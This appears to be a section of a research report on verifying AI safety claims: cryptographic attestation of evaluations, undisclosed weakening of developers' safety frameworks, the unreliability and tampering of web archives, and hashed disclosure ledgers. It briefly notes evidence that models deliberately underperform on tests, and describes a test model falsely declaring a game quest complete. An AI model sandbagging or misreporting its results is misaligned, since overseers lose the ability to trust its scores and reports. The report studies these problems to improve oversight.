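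DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, appears to be the largest model for which anyone has presented a zero-knowledge proof system. It has more than 5,000 times as many weights as the small GPT-2. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes the system, ZK-DeepSeek, and reports that the proof's size and the time needed to check it don't grow with the model. But a short proof can still take a lot of computation to produce, and a safety test may need millions of tokens. For now, enclaves look more practical for whole tests. Zero-knowledge proofs make more sense for checking a sample of answers when the two sides can't agree on a chip maker to trust.

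### Weak tests and missing tests

Both methods prove that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, even if the test is bad. Bronder's experiments show how much the test can matter. An AI model played a text adventure game and then had to declare whether it had completed its quest. The game ended automatically when a player succeeded, so any claim of completion was false.

At first the model could declare the quest complete or unreachable, and it did one or the other in 38 of 40 games. Bronder then ran the same four game worlds with a third option, "incomplete". The model chose that in 28 of 40 games and declared the quest complete or unreachable in only seven. In a separate comparison, adding one sentence that explained how to win cut false verdicts from 18 in 59 games to none in 58. A developer could honestly attest to either version, and the choice could make the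 same model look reckless or careful. Bronder tested only one player model in one invented world, so the size of these effects may not carry over to other tests.

Software can also record an answer wrongly. In one game the model wrote "But I do not halt yet", and the program that interpreted its messages logged this as a decision to stop and declare the quest complete. An enclave would have signed the resulting score despite the error.

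An attestation also cannot show that the model did its best, because a hash does not measure effort. Schnabl and colleagues mention evidence that models can deliberately underperform in tests. In tests for dangerous abilities, a tester can get the same reassuringly low score by writing poor instructions or allowing too few attempts. Vaccaro's form would at least record those instructions and limits before the score exists.

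The design by Schnabl and colleagues still allows selective disclosure. It doesn't defend against someone who cuts the enclave's connection, so a developer running the computer could repeat an audit and let only the best result reach the log. The enclave publishes a first statement when it starts, before it receives any model. A log of those statements would reveal audits that started but have no published result, though not which model they were testing.

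Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, propose rules for counting every start and ask whether AI agents that report discoveries needed the experiments they ran. After an agent reports a result, fresh copies get the same starting information but none of its experimental findings. If any copy reaches the same score, the claim fails. Across two audits, all 96 fresh attempts fell short. If the true success rate were p, the chance of 96 failures would be (1 − p)⁹⁶, which drops to 1% when p is 4.7%. Ning and colleagues conclude, with 99% confidence, that a fresh copy would succeed less than 4.7% of the time.

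That calculation would mean little if they had run ten audits and reported only the two that worked. Their protocol therefore sets a total allowance for false conclusions in advance, and every audit uses part of it, including those that fail or stop halfway. A 5% allowance, for example, would cover five audits at 1% each, and a sixth would not count. An independent authority is supposed to approve each plan and record it before the run, so that others can see if an audit is missing. No such authority has taken part yet. Ning and colleagues ran and checked all the audits themselves, and each record is flagged as having no formal certificate.

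## How AI developers' safety commitments have been revised

A safety test does little good unless the developer acts on its result. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first policy on how a developer would do so, and twelve developers have now published one. Researchers call these policies safety frameworks, though developers use names such as Responsible Scaling Policy, Preparedness Framework and Frontier Safety Framework. Developers revise them often, so outsiders checking whether a company has kept its commitments have to find out which version applied, what the next one changed and whether the company disclosed the change.

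### What a framework promises

Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments. Anthropic (2026) says its original policy required the company to guard a model more strictly against misuse and theft if, for example, the model became able to help someone make a biological weapon.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes what a complete framework would contain. The developer would explain how it looks for risks, including unfamiliar ones, and state how much risk it will accept. It would list measurable warning signs and the safeguard each one triggers, and promise to pause development or release if a safeguard isn't ready. It would also say who makes these decisions and who checks them.

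Stelling and colleagues scored twelve AI developers' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on every criterion would have scored 54%. No developer reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing. Such wording makes it hard to prove that a company broke a promise. Stelling and colleagues also found commitments that had become weaker between versions without a clear justification. They warned that without a list of changes, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is adapting sensibly or retreating from its commitments.

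### Tracing 710 commitments

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much of this change developers disclose. Zhu collected 43 versions of the twelve frameworks, nine related documents, and any explanations the developers had published for the revisions. The collection includes a SHA-256 hash of every file, so anyone can check that their copy matches Zhu's.

Seven developers had published more than one numbered or dated version, for a total of 19 revisions. Anthropic explained five of its revisions with a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. Developers published a list of changes for six other revisions and described the changes in prose for four more. xAI explained none of its four revisions. Zhu traced 12 of the 19 revisions, leaving out the five with redlines and two others.

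Zhu compared the versions one commitment at a time, counting as a commitment any statement in which the developer commits itself to a practice, however weakly. For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the newer version and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Zhu then searched the newer version for additions. The two steps produced 710 entries.

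A change counted as material if it altered what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how firmly it binds the company, what the company will publish or what happens as a result. Rewording a sentence did not count unless it changed one of these, as replacing "will" with "may" does.

For each material change, Zhu asked whether somebody who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. If so, the change was announced. If the account identified the commitment, or the group it belonged to, but not what had happened to it, the change was partly announced. If the account did neither, the change was silent. Zhu calculated two rates:

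strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

### Two changes in detail

Google DeepMind's framework has a threshold for models that speed up AI research. In version 2.0, a model reached the threshold if it "can or has been used" to substantially accelerate AI progress "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0, published in September 2025, the model must have been used this way, and the acceleration is "from historical rates". Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Zhu classed the change as a weakening that the company had partly announced, because readers would know that the definitions had changed but not that this one no longer included a number.

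One reasonable objection is that "e.g." introduces an example, and under Zhu's own rules altering an illustrative example is not material. But the threshold also lost its baseline years and the word "can". A model that could double the pace of research, but that nobody has yet used to do so, would have crossed the old threshold but not the new one.

In the second example, OpenAI promised in the first version of its framework, from December 2023, to "continue to enable external research and government access" so that outsiders could test its models more thoroughly. The closest passage in version 2, from April 2025, is a clause on third-party evaluation that leaves the decision to OpenAI. Whether OpenAI removed or only weakened the promise is debatable. Zhu first recorded it as removed, then changed this to weakened after three repeat codings all pointed to the third-party clause. Either way,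 none of the twelve changes listed in the new version covers this one, so Zhu classed it as silent.

Developers sometimes say clearly that they have loosened a commitment. Meta states in the list of changes for its 2026 framework that the rule for high-risk models changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

### What the counts show

In the eight revisions that came with an account of what changed, Zhu found 392 material changes. Developers fully announced 140, partly announced 134 and left out 118. They therefore left out 30% of the changes, or 64% if partly announced changes count as omissions.

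| Revision | Form of account | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Prose | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | List | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Prose | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
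| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | List | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | List | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Prose | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |

These rates leave out xAI, which made 88 material changes and explained none. Counting those changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%. A company that describes a change to a whole section may reasonably think it has told readers enough. When Zhu counted sections instead of individual commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

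Longer explanations did not clearly help. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 runs to more than 14,000 words but fully identifies only a third of the changes. Lists did slightly better than prose, but the difference could be due to chance. As a check, Zhu also traced one redlined revision, Anthropic's update from version 3.0 to 3.1, which contained five material changes. The redline marked all five, while Anthropic's two accompanying written summaries fully identified only three. Anthropic's policy page has redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0, the largest revision.

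Across all twelve revisions, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened or removed a commitment or moved it to another document. Zhu counted changes that both tightened and loosened a commitment as weakenings, but excluding them only lowers the share to 70%. Developers also added 173 new commitments, so the 230 changes that loosened commitments made up just under half of all material changes.

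By the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent, against 52% of strengthenings. By the lenient standard, the shares were nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. Developers left weakenings out of their accounts about as often as strengthenings, but they were more likely to be vague about the weakenings they did include. The comparison rests on only 54 strengthenings, two of them from OpenAI and four from Anthropic's version 3.0.

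Zhu considers two explanations from the sociology of organisations. The people who write a list of changes may record only the ones they intended, which would explain the unmentioned changes in both directions. Organisations may also advertise what they add and say less about what they loosen, which would explain the vagueness. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive.

### New text under an old label

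In nine cases, a developer replaced a framework file without changing its version label. Most of the changes were trivial, such as Google DeepMind correcting the spelling of a contributor's surname and Microsoft repairing broken text. The two material changes were both in version 1.1 of Meta's Frontier AI Framework.

Meta deleted "most advanced" and "match or" from the statement of which models the framework covers, so it no longer covered models that only matched the best existing ones. Meta had also said it would refuse to release a model that gave significant help towards "a catastrophic outcome", and the later version changed that phrase to "a threat scenario".

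Two people could therefore quote different promises from "version 1.1" and both quote it accurately. A reader who has only the later file cannot tell that the earlier one was different, and Zhu had to get that file from the Internet Archive.

### How firm the figures are

No second person coded the changes independently. An AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, helped with the first pass, and Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually. The same model then repeated the coding three times without access to the earlier codes. Zhu re-examined the 249 entries where any repeat differed, had fresh copies of the model code them again, and settled the remaining differences. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 entries.

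The models agreed well on whether a change was material and on its direction, but they agreed poorly with Zhu on whether a developer had announced it. The two other models scored 0.59 and 0.60 on the usual scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. Researchers want at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partly announced.

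The re-examination lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, because many changes that Zhu had called silent were reclassified as partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The finding that developers fail to identify most changes clearly is therefore more reliable than the exact share of changes they omit altogether.

All the models came from Anthropic, whose two revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes. Excluding Anthropic's revisions, 67% of changes to existing commitments are still weakenings. Zhu also has nothing to compare the rates with, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusually high. Companies in other industries may describe revisions to their safety rules just as badly.

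### Outsiders who watch for edits

The Midas Project, the group that questioned Google about Deep Think, runs a website called Watchtower that logs edits to AI companies' policy pages, including unannounced ones. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*, the group noticed in 2025 that Anthropic had deleted several promises from its transparency pages, apparently without notice. The promises, made to the White House in 2023, included sharing information about AI risks with governments and other companies, and doing research on bias and discrimination. Anthropic's promises about AI-generated sexual images stayed up. The deletion doesn't show that Anthropic's conduct changed, but anyone who wants to hold the company to the deleted promises needs an earlier copy of the pages.

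Watchtower also checks whether companies follow their frameworks. In August 2025 xAI promised not to release a model that lied at least half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. According to Gallagher, it released a coding model a week later that scored 71.9%, and argued that the rule did not apply to coding models. A later model scored 49%. In June 2026, without publishing an explanation, xAI replaced the numerical limit with a general statement about acceptable risk, according to Zhu, so outsiders no longer have a number to compare with the next model's score.

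Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported criticism of version 2 of OpenAI's framework the day after it appeared. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular purpose) and accused it of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". Zhu's comparison supports the word "quietly", because OpenAI's list of twelve changes omits this one. Other critics attacked a change that OpenAI had listed, a clause that lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

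### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The most disputed revision changed the strongest promise in any framework. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling" of its models (training larger and more capable ones), delay their release, or both, if its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities.

The pledge disappeared in stages. In version 2.0 (October 2024), Anthropic dropped that sentence and promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" if it could not put the required safeguards in place immediately. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision. The policy still contained narrower promises to pause, including one to stop training a model until its security against theft was strong enough.

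Anthropic gave up those promises too in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. The new policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the strictest safeguards are now among the recommendations. Anthropic still says it will delay a highly capable model if necessary, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one like it. In return, it promised a public list of safety goals and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

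Zhu counts the end of the pause pledge as announced, because Anthropic explained at length that it was loosening its unilateral commitments. But the announcement does not contain the word "pause", so a reader unfamiliar with the policy could have finished it without learning that the pledge had been dropped.

Williams and Freund argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the pledge was always conditional. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a catastrophe. Version 2.0 broadened this exception so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones.

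### The case for commitments that can change

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and led the work on version 3.0, thinks the original was badly designed because it required guessing which safeguards would suit models several generations away. If the guess was wrong, a binding promise would force the company to do something useless or harmful and take staff away from more valuable safety work. He suspects, for example, that Anthropic's focus on preventing theft of its models led it to neglect less glamorous kinds of security.

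Karnofsky's best argument is about the honesty of the tests. Under the old policy, deciding that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to stop work while its competitors continued. Everyone involved in the assessment therefore had a strong reason to conclude that the model was not that capable, or that its safeguards were good enough. Gallagher quotes him describing "an enormous amount of pressure", which he felt himself, though he does not think it led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. He argues that without the threat of a pause, staff can report the risk as they see it.

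A pause might not have persuaded anyone either. Anthropic's models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't make a strong case that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high, and a long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results. Karnofsky expects that if Anthropic paused on such evidence, others would see it as alarmist and less careful companies would take the lead.

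Some of the required safeguards may also have been unattainable. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that stopping the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Karnofsky thinks a promise motivates people when it is ambitious but achievable. He credits the old policy with getting many departments to work together to stop AI models from helping people make biological weapons. He thinks the more distant goals had no such effect, because nobody could see how to reach them.

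He argues that if people treat every loosening of a commitment as a betrayal, companies will promise only what they are certain to do anyway. He would have pushed for a much less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had known how hard it would be to revise.

### The case against

Many critics accept that Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy but still think it broke a promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an April 2026 blog post by thezvi, sets out this view in detail. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic employee, had told a sceptic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear" and accused the sceptic of not having read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses tied to the mast. Such assurances gave people who worried about AI a reason to work for Anthropic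 or to stop criticising it. Hubinger has since replied that the policy made clear where the lines were, not that they would never move.

The exception for reckless competitors is only a partial defence of the new policy. Version 2 let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another company had crossed a threshold or was about to, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the danger. As thezvi points out, the new policy lets Anthropic cross the threshold first, when the danger it adds could be large.

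Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release dangerous models, because breaking an explicit pledge would have attracted far more attention than publishing an unfavourable risk report. They also worry that other companies will copy the retreat without adopting the new reports. They still mildly favour the change, because they think Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause and they prefer an open change to a promise the company would not have kept.

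Karnofsky's argument about honest testing is a reason not to let a company be the only judge of whether its model has crossed a threshold with serious consequences for the company. It does not show that those consequences had to be removed, because Anthropic could have kept them and let outsiders judge. Anthropic replies that few organisations are both qualified and independent enough, and version 3.0 requires outside review of its risk reports only in narrow circumstances. For now, the company mostly assesses itself, although its conclusions have fewer consequences.

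Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (July 2026) describes a review in which seven experts concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the review, campaigns for strong action on AI risk, and several of the reviewers share its concerns.

Dated copies settle only part of this argument. Anyone can read the 2023 sentence and confirm that it is missing from later versions, but much of Habryka's complaint is about what employees said in private, which the copies don't record. The copies also can't make Anthropic pause, since the company changed its policy openly.

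### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the act, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires the largest developers to publish a framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. If they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following the framework. According to Stelling and colleagues, fines can reach $1 million per violation, though it is unclear what counts as a violation.

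The law gives legal force to frameworks that previously had none, but only to their current versions. A developer that wants to release a model its framework forbids can first rewrite the framework and publish a reason. The law also sets no minimum standard for how strict a framework must be, and Gallagher argues that Anthropic took advantage of this. Shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate and much vaguer Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it and left its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

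The compliance framework lists the changes in each version, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three versions from the website that hosted them. Readers can learn that Anthropic "revised risk tiers" in March 2026, for example, but not what the tiers were before.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, signatories commit to creating, implementing and updating a safety framework, and to notifying the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. Zhu reports that they must assess the framework at least every twelve months, attach a list of changes to each update explaining how and why the framework changed, and send the update to the AI Office within five business days. The public may see less, because the code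 requires companies to publish only summaries, and only where necessary.

A company can also weaken a voluntary commitment to match a legal minimum. Microsoft used to commit to discussing improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, which it described in its list of changes as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations".

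### Listing every change

Zhu argues that both sets of rules require the wrong thing. A justification tells readers why a company revised its framework, and even a list of changes can consist of general statements like Microsoft's. The five revisions finished after SB 53 took effect had a strict rate of 67%, compared with 60% for the three finished before it. Eight revisions are too few to show whether the law had any effect, but they give no sign that developers have become more open.

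Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment and say whether the change strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. The AI Office could start checking without a new law, since signatories already send it each update. The lists would also help auditors, because an auditor who sees only the current framework will accept every earlier weakening as part of the baseline.

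The proposal would also avoid the judgement the coders found hardest. They disagreed about whether a vague sentence counts as an announcement, but it would be clear whether a required list includes a particular change.

Redlines would be the easiest way to comply, and Zhu would accept them, but a developer could hide an important weakening among hundreds of trivial edits. In the redlined revision that Zhu traced, six of the 15 marked passages were only editorial, and Anthropic never stated the direction of two of the five material changes. Developers might also respond by making fewer and vaguer promises, which would leave them fewer changes to list. To prevent that, a regulator would also have to set minimum contents for the frameworks, because timestamps and lists of changes can't ensure them.

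## Web archives as witnesses

Zhu could show that Meta had changed its framework while keeping the old version number only because the Internet Archive had kept the earlier file. Such evidence depends on the archive's copy being accurate. Researchers have found several ways an archived page can differ from what readers originally saw, and in February 2026 Wikipedia editors caught the operator of another popular archive altering stored pages during a feud.

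### What the date on a capture means

The Wayback Machine relies on a crawler, a program that works through a queue of web addresses. It downloads each page, saves it to a file with the server's reply, and adds any new links to the queue. Anyone can also submit an address through a form called "Save Page Now". The address of each copy includes the time of capture as 14 digits, so 20001110101700 means 10:17 on 10 November 2000, in Universal Time.

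The capture date on an archived copy is when the crawler received the page, so, like a timestamp, it gives only the latest date the owner could have published it. The copy also records only what the site sent to the crawler, which may differ from what it sent to other visitors.

A web page is usually made of many files, including images, style sheets and scripts. Aturban, Klein and colleagues found in *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web* that the typical archived page in their sample had 32 files besides the main one. An archive's crawler may save these files at different times. When someone opens the copy, the Wayback Machine supplies the saved version of each file closest in time to the main page. In one example the logo was saved three minutes after the page, but the gap can be years.

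An archived page may include images saved on a different date from its text. This does no harm if the image is an old logo that never changed. But suppose a company's policy page displays its risk thresholds as an image. If the crawler saved the page in March and next saved the image in September, after the company had loosened the thresholds, the Wayback Machine would show the September thresholds on a page dated March.

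Sometimes the main page itself comes from a different date than the one requested. Aturban and colleagues asked one archive for a page captured on 28 August 2008 and received it. Six weeks later, the same request led to a capture from 2 November 2009 with different content. Viewing an archived page can also change it. When they opened a page with a missing image, this prompted the Internet Archive to fetch the image from the live site, and the next day the old page included it.

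This problem affects a policy's wording less than its images, because the words are usually all in the main file. If the policy is a PDF, it has its own address and capture date, so a saved copy of the page that links to it does not prove that the archive saved the PDF.

### Archived pages in court

Lawyers use Wayback Machine copies in civil, criminal and patent cases, according to *Measuring and Improving Security and Privacy on the Web* (Lerner, 2017). In a patent case, for example, a dated copy of a page that already described the invention can defeat the patent, because a patent must cover something new.

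As with other documents, the side that offers an archived page has to give the court good reason to believe it is what they say it is. Some legal scholars think the ordinary rules for internet evidence work well enough for archives, while others want courts to make archived pages easier to use. Lerner mentions advice that lawyers hire an expert to explain an archive's technical limits. A court can admit a copy without deciding that it is accurate, and the Internet Archive disclaims responsibility for the reliability of what it holds.

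Disputes outside court can be just as hard to settle. In December 2017 Joy-Ann Reid, an American television host, apologised for insensitive blog posts she had written about a decade earlier. The following April she said someone had tampered with her blog, the archived copies or both. The Internet Archive denied that anyone had hacked its copies. Aturban and colleagues point out that the Archive's case would have been stronger if an independent service had been checking those copies for changes.

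### Making an old page show new content

Lerner, Kohno and Roesner (2017), in *Rewriting History: Changing the Archived Web from the Present*, showed that outsiders could alter what an archived page displays without breaking into the archive. An archived 2011 copy of the Reuters home page still tried to load a file from a web address that nobody owned any more, so they bought the address. This let them replace headlines and pictures on the archived page for everyone who viewed it. They turned the attack off after confirming that it worked.

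Visitors' browsers showed altered content, but the stored capture never changed. The researchers found two other weaknesses with similar effects. One let files from different websites interfere with each other once the archive served them all from its own address. The other let an attacker supply a file that the archive had failed to save.

Lerner's dissertation reports that 74% of archived copies of the 500 most popular websites of the previous 20 years had a weakness that would let somebody take complete control of the page. In a sample from the top million sites, the figure was 65%. In 991 legal documents that cited archived pages, the researchers found 37 websites whose cited copies were open to complete control.

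These figures are counts of pages that somebody could have altered. In most cases, only the owner of one particular web address could have done it, and the researchers knew of no real attack. The Internet Archive responded quickly by having browsers block files from outside the archive and adding a feature that shows the capture date of each part of a page.

The fixes did not end the problem. *The Power to Never Be Wrong* (Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a website's owner could manipulate archived copies of its own pages. The test had each of eight archives save at least 195 pages from websites that the researchers controlled. In seven of the archives, including the Wayback Machine, the owner could prepare a page so that its archived copy could be changed later. The exception was archive.today, which removes all scripts from the pages it stores.

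All eight could also be tricked into saving something other than what ordinary visitors saw. This is harder to discover afterwards because the stored copy can look normal. Kirchner's team warned the archives in April 2025. Perma.cc, which Harvard's library runs, released several fixes, and the Internet Archive was discussing its own fixes with the team.

### Hashing the same page twice

Getting the same hash from an archived page today and next year would show that the page had not changed. Aturban and colleagues tested whether hashes stay the same for 16,627 pages from 17 public archives. They downloaded each page 39 times between November 2017 and January 2019, using a browser that ran scripts as a visitor's would. Each time, they used Merkle trees to combine the hashes of the page and all its parts into one hash. They left out the banners and other code that archives add, since those were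 bound to change.

Across 39 downloads, 1,920 pages (12%) gave the same hash every time, while 2,670 gave a different one on each download. For about 40% of pages, the hash had changed by the second download.

The hashes changed mostly for mundane reasons. One page contained a script that chose among three header pictures at random. Some downloads failed halfway. Archives upgraded their software, filled in missing images or switched to a different capture of the same file. One archive used a security service that disguised email addresses differently each time, so every page with an email address got a new hash.

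None of this suggests tampering, but real tampering would be hard to spot among so many harmless changes. Hashing still works on the original files that crawlers write, but the Internet Archive and most other archives don't let the public download them, so an outsider can usually check only the displayed page. Todd's timestamps on the Internet Archive's collection, described earlier, don't solve this, and *Blockchain Can Not Be Used To Verify Replayed Archived Web Pages* (Nelson, 2018) objected to the idea that they could. The Internet Archive publishes hashes of its captures, but anyone who could alter the captures might be able to alter the hashes too.

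### The archive that edited its own pages

Archive.today saves pages on request and is popular partly because it gets around newspapers' paywalls. Its operator is anonymous. In 2023 the blogger Jani Patokallio published a post trying to identify who ran it.

In January 2026, users noticed a script on the page where archive.today checks that visitors are human. It made each visitor's browser request Patokallio's blog in the background, so that the combined traffic would overwhelm it. According to Mitchsavl's *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content*, a volunteer Wikipedia editor raised the script on 5 February, and a formal discussion began two days later. Many editors didn't want to send readers to a site that used their computers to attack another site. The main argument for keeping the links was that many of the sources existed nowhere else.

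On 18 February editors found that the archive had also changed stored pages. According to Tom's Hardware's *Wikipedia officially blacklists all links to Archive Today over bizarre DDOS attack*, it had replaced the name "Nora" with Patokallio's in a saved copy of someone else's blog post, so that he seemed to have written comments there. The operator later changed the name back, but an editor had posted links to archived copies of the altered pages. Without copies held elsewhere, readers would have had to take the editors' word that the pages had been altered.

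The discussion closed on 20 February with a decision to remove every link and eventually block new ones. heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of links* reports more than 695,000 links on about 400,000 pages. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that 15% of them, or roughly 100,000, had no replacement.

Some editors thought this went too far. In the comments on Mitchsavl's article, one complained that the discussion had closed about seven hours after the report of tampering, and that a single exceptional case did not show that the operator altered pages in general. That is true, and most of the stored pages are probably accurate. But readers can't tell which ones are accurate without comparing them to a second copy, and encyclopedia editors need sources they can trust without that check.

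Of the eight services in Kirchner's study, only Archive.today kept copies that a site owner could not change after capture. But it offered no protection against the person who ran it, a weakness shared by every archive with a single operator. The Internet Archive is a known organisation with a reputation to lose, which makes deliberate forgery much less likely, but its readers still rely on its staff and its security.

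LOCKSS, a system used by libraries, is a better model. Many institutions hold copies of the same material, compare them and repair any that differ. According to DSHR's Blog (2017), the system's designers assumed that governments and companies would try to rewrite history, and wanted no central point that an attacker could take over.

### Pages that archives never save

Checking an Internet Archive capture against a second archive is becoming harder. *The Wayback Machine is now much larger than the sum of all* (2025), by Old Dominion University's WS-DL research group, cites a 2014 study that could retrieve the full list of captures for 55% of its sample from the three largest archives other than the Internet Archive. In the group's own, different sample, the figure was below 7%. For most pages, then, there may be no second archive to confirm when a claim was made.

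The Internet Archive is also vulnerable. In October 2024 attackers defaced its home page and stole the login details of 31 million accounts. They did not take archived pages, but the breach showed that intruders could get into an organisation holding the only copy of much of the old web. Those copies matter because web pages disappear quickly. Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) cites a study of 27.3 million web addresses, about 65% of which no longer worked in 2023.

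More sites are blocking the Wayback Machine's crawler. News publishers fear that AI companies will collect their articles from the archive as training data. In April, Lozo (2026) reported in *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine* that 241 sites were refusing the crawler, including those of 23 news organisations. In May, Deck and Tameez (2026) found in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* that large American newspaper chains were also restricting access. Mark Graham, who directs the Wayback Machine, says it already limits bulk copying, and he was negotiating to regain access.

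Publishers can keep their own archives, but those won't help a reader who suspects that a publisher has quietly changed a story. Without independent copies, readers lose a way to check news reports of what a company's executives said about AI risk and when.

An AI developer could block archives from its policy pages in the same way. The Wayback Machine's crawler is easy to recognise, because all 19 internet addresses that Kirchner's team saw it use belonged to the Internet Archive's own network. A site's owner can also use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers to stay away. The archives in Kirchner's tests ignored such files when somebody asked them to save a page. But when Lerner retrieved 2016 copies of popular sites, the Wayback Machine did not show some files because of robots.txt instructions. Some archives also let people request the deletion of stored copies. A company that regretted an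 old promise would find blocking or deletion simpler than forging an old page, and easier to explain if anyone noticed.

### How to preserve a policy page

Suppose Moreau wants to be able to prove in 2028 what a company's safety policy said in March 2026. She can prepare in four steps, preferably on the same day in case the company edits the policy in between.

1. She saves the original file, which means the PDF itself or the page's main file, rather than a screenshot or an archive's version. She now has the exact wording even if the company deletes it. She needs a file for the later steps too, because timestamping services don't accept web addresses, as Aturban, Nelson and Weigle (2017), in *Difficulties of Timestamping Archived Web Pages*, found.
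2. She hashes the file with SHA-256 and publishes the hash. Anyone who later receives a copy can check that it matches the one she saved, and she can't alter her own copy unnoticed.
3. She timestamps the hash with a signed token, OpenTimestamps or both. This proves that the file existed in March 2026, so nobody can accuse her of inventing it after the company broke its promise. It doesn't prove that the company wrote it, because she could have forged a policy and stamped it that afternoon.
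4. She asks two archives run by different organisations, such as the Wayback Machine and Perma.cc, to save the same address. Each fetches the policy from the company's own server, which is evidence that it came from the company. With two archives, she still has a witness if one loses its copy, removes it at the company's request or turns out to be dishonest.

If the policy is a PDF, she should submit the PDF's direct address, then download the archived copies and hash them. Archives rewrite the links in web pages but generally leave PDFs unchanged, so the hashes should match hers. A match connects her timestamp to a file that came from the company's server. For an ordinary web page, the hashes will probably differ and she will have to compare the text instead. She can also ask both archives to save the page where she published her hash. *Archive Assisted Archival Fixity Verification Framework*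 (Aturban, Alam and colleagues, 2019) proposes a similar use of several archives to protect each other's hashes.

If the company blocks both archives, Moreau can ask a few people with no connection to her or each other to download and timestamp the PDF on the same day. It would be hard to dismiss the PDF as a forgery if a journalist, a rival company and a university library all had copies with the same hash.

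## Sealed and dated claims about AI

Web archives can show what a company published, but not what it knew and withheld. AI developers now announce that their models have made discoveries they consider too dangerous to publish, and ask the public to believe the discoveries exist. Anthropic has backed thousands of these claims with hashes, but in December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI made a far more alarming claim without a hash.

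### A ledger of software flaws

Anthropic uses its AI models to look for security flaws in open-source software. Attackers could exploit a flaw before the maintainers fix it, so Anthropic reports each one privately and aims to wait about 90 days before publishing it. In the meantime, it lists a hash of the finding in a public table called the disclosure ledger. The ledger uses SHA-3-512, a hash function that is newer than SHA-256 and produces 128 hexadecimal characters.

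As of 2 November 2026, the ledger held 7,349 hashes and the models had produced 37,966 possible flaws, according to Anthropic (2026). Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic counted 5,087 findings as "disclosed", meaning that somebody had told the maintainers, not the public. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 reports and fixed 629 flaws.

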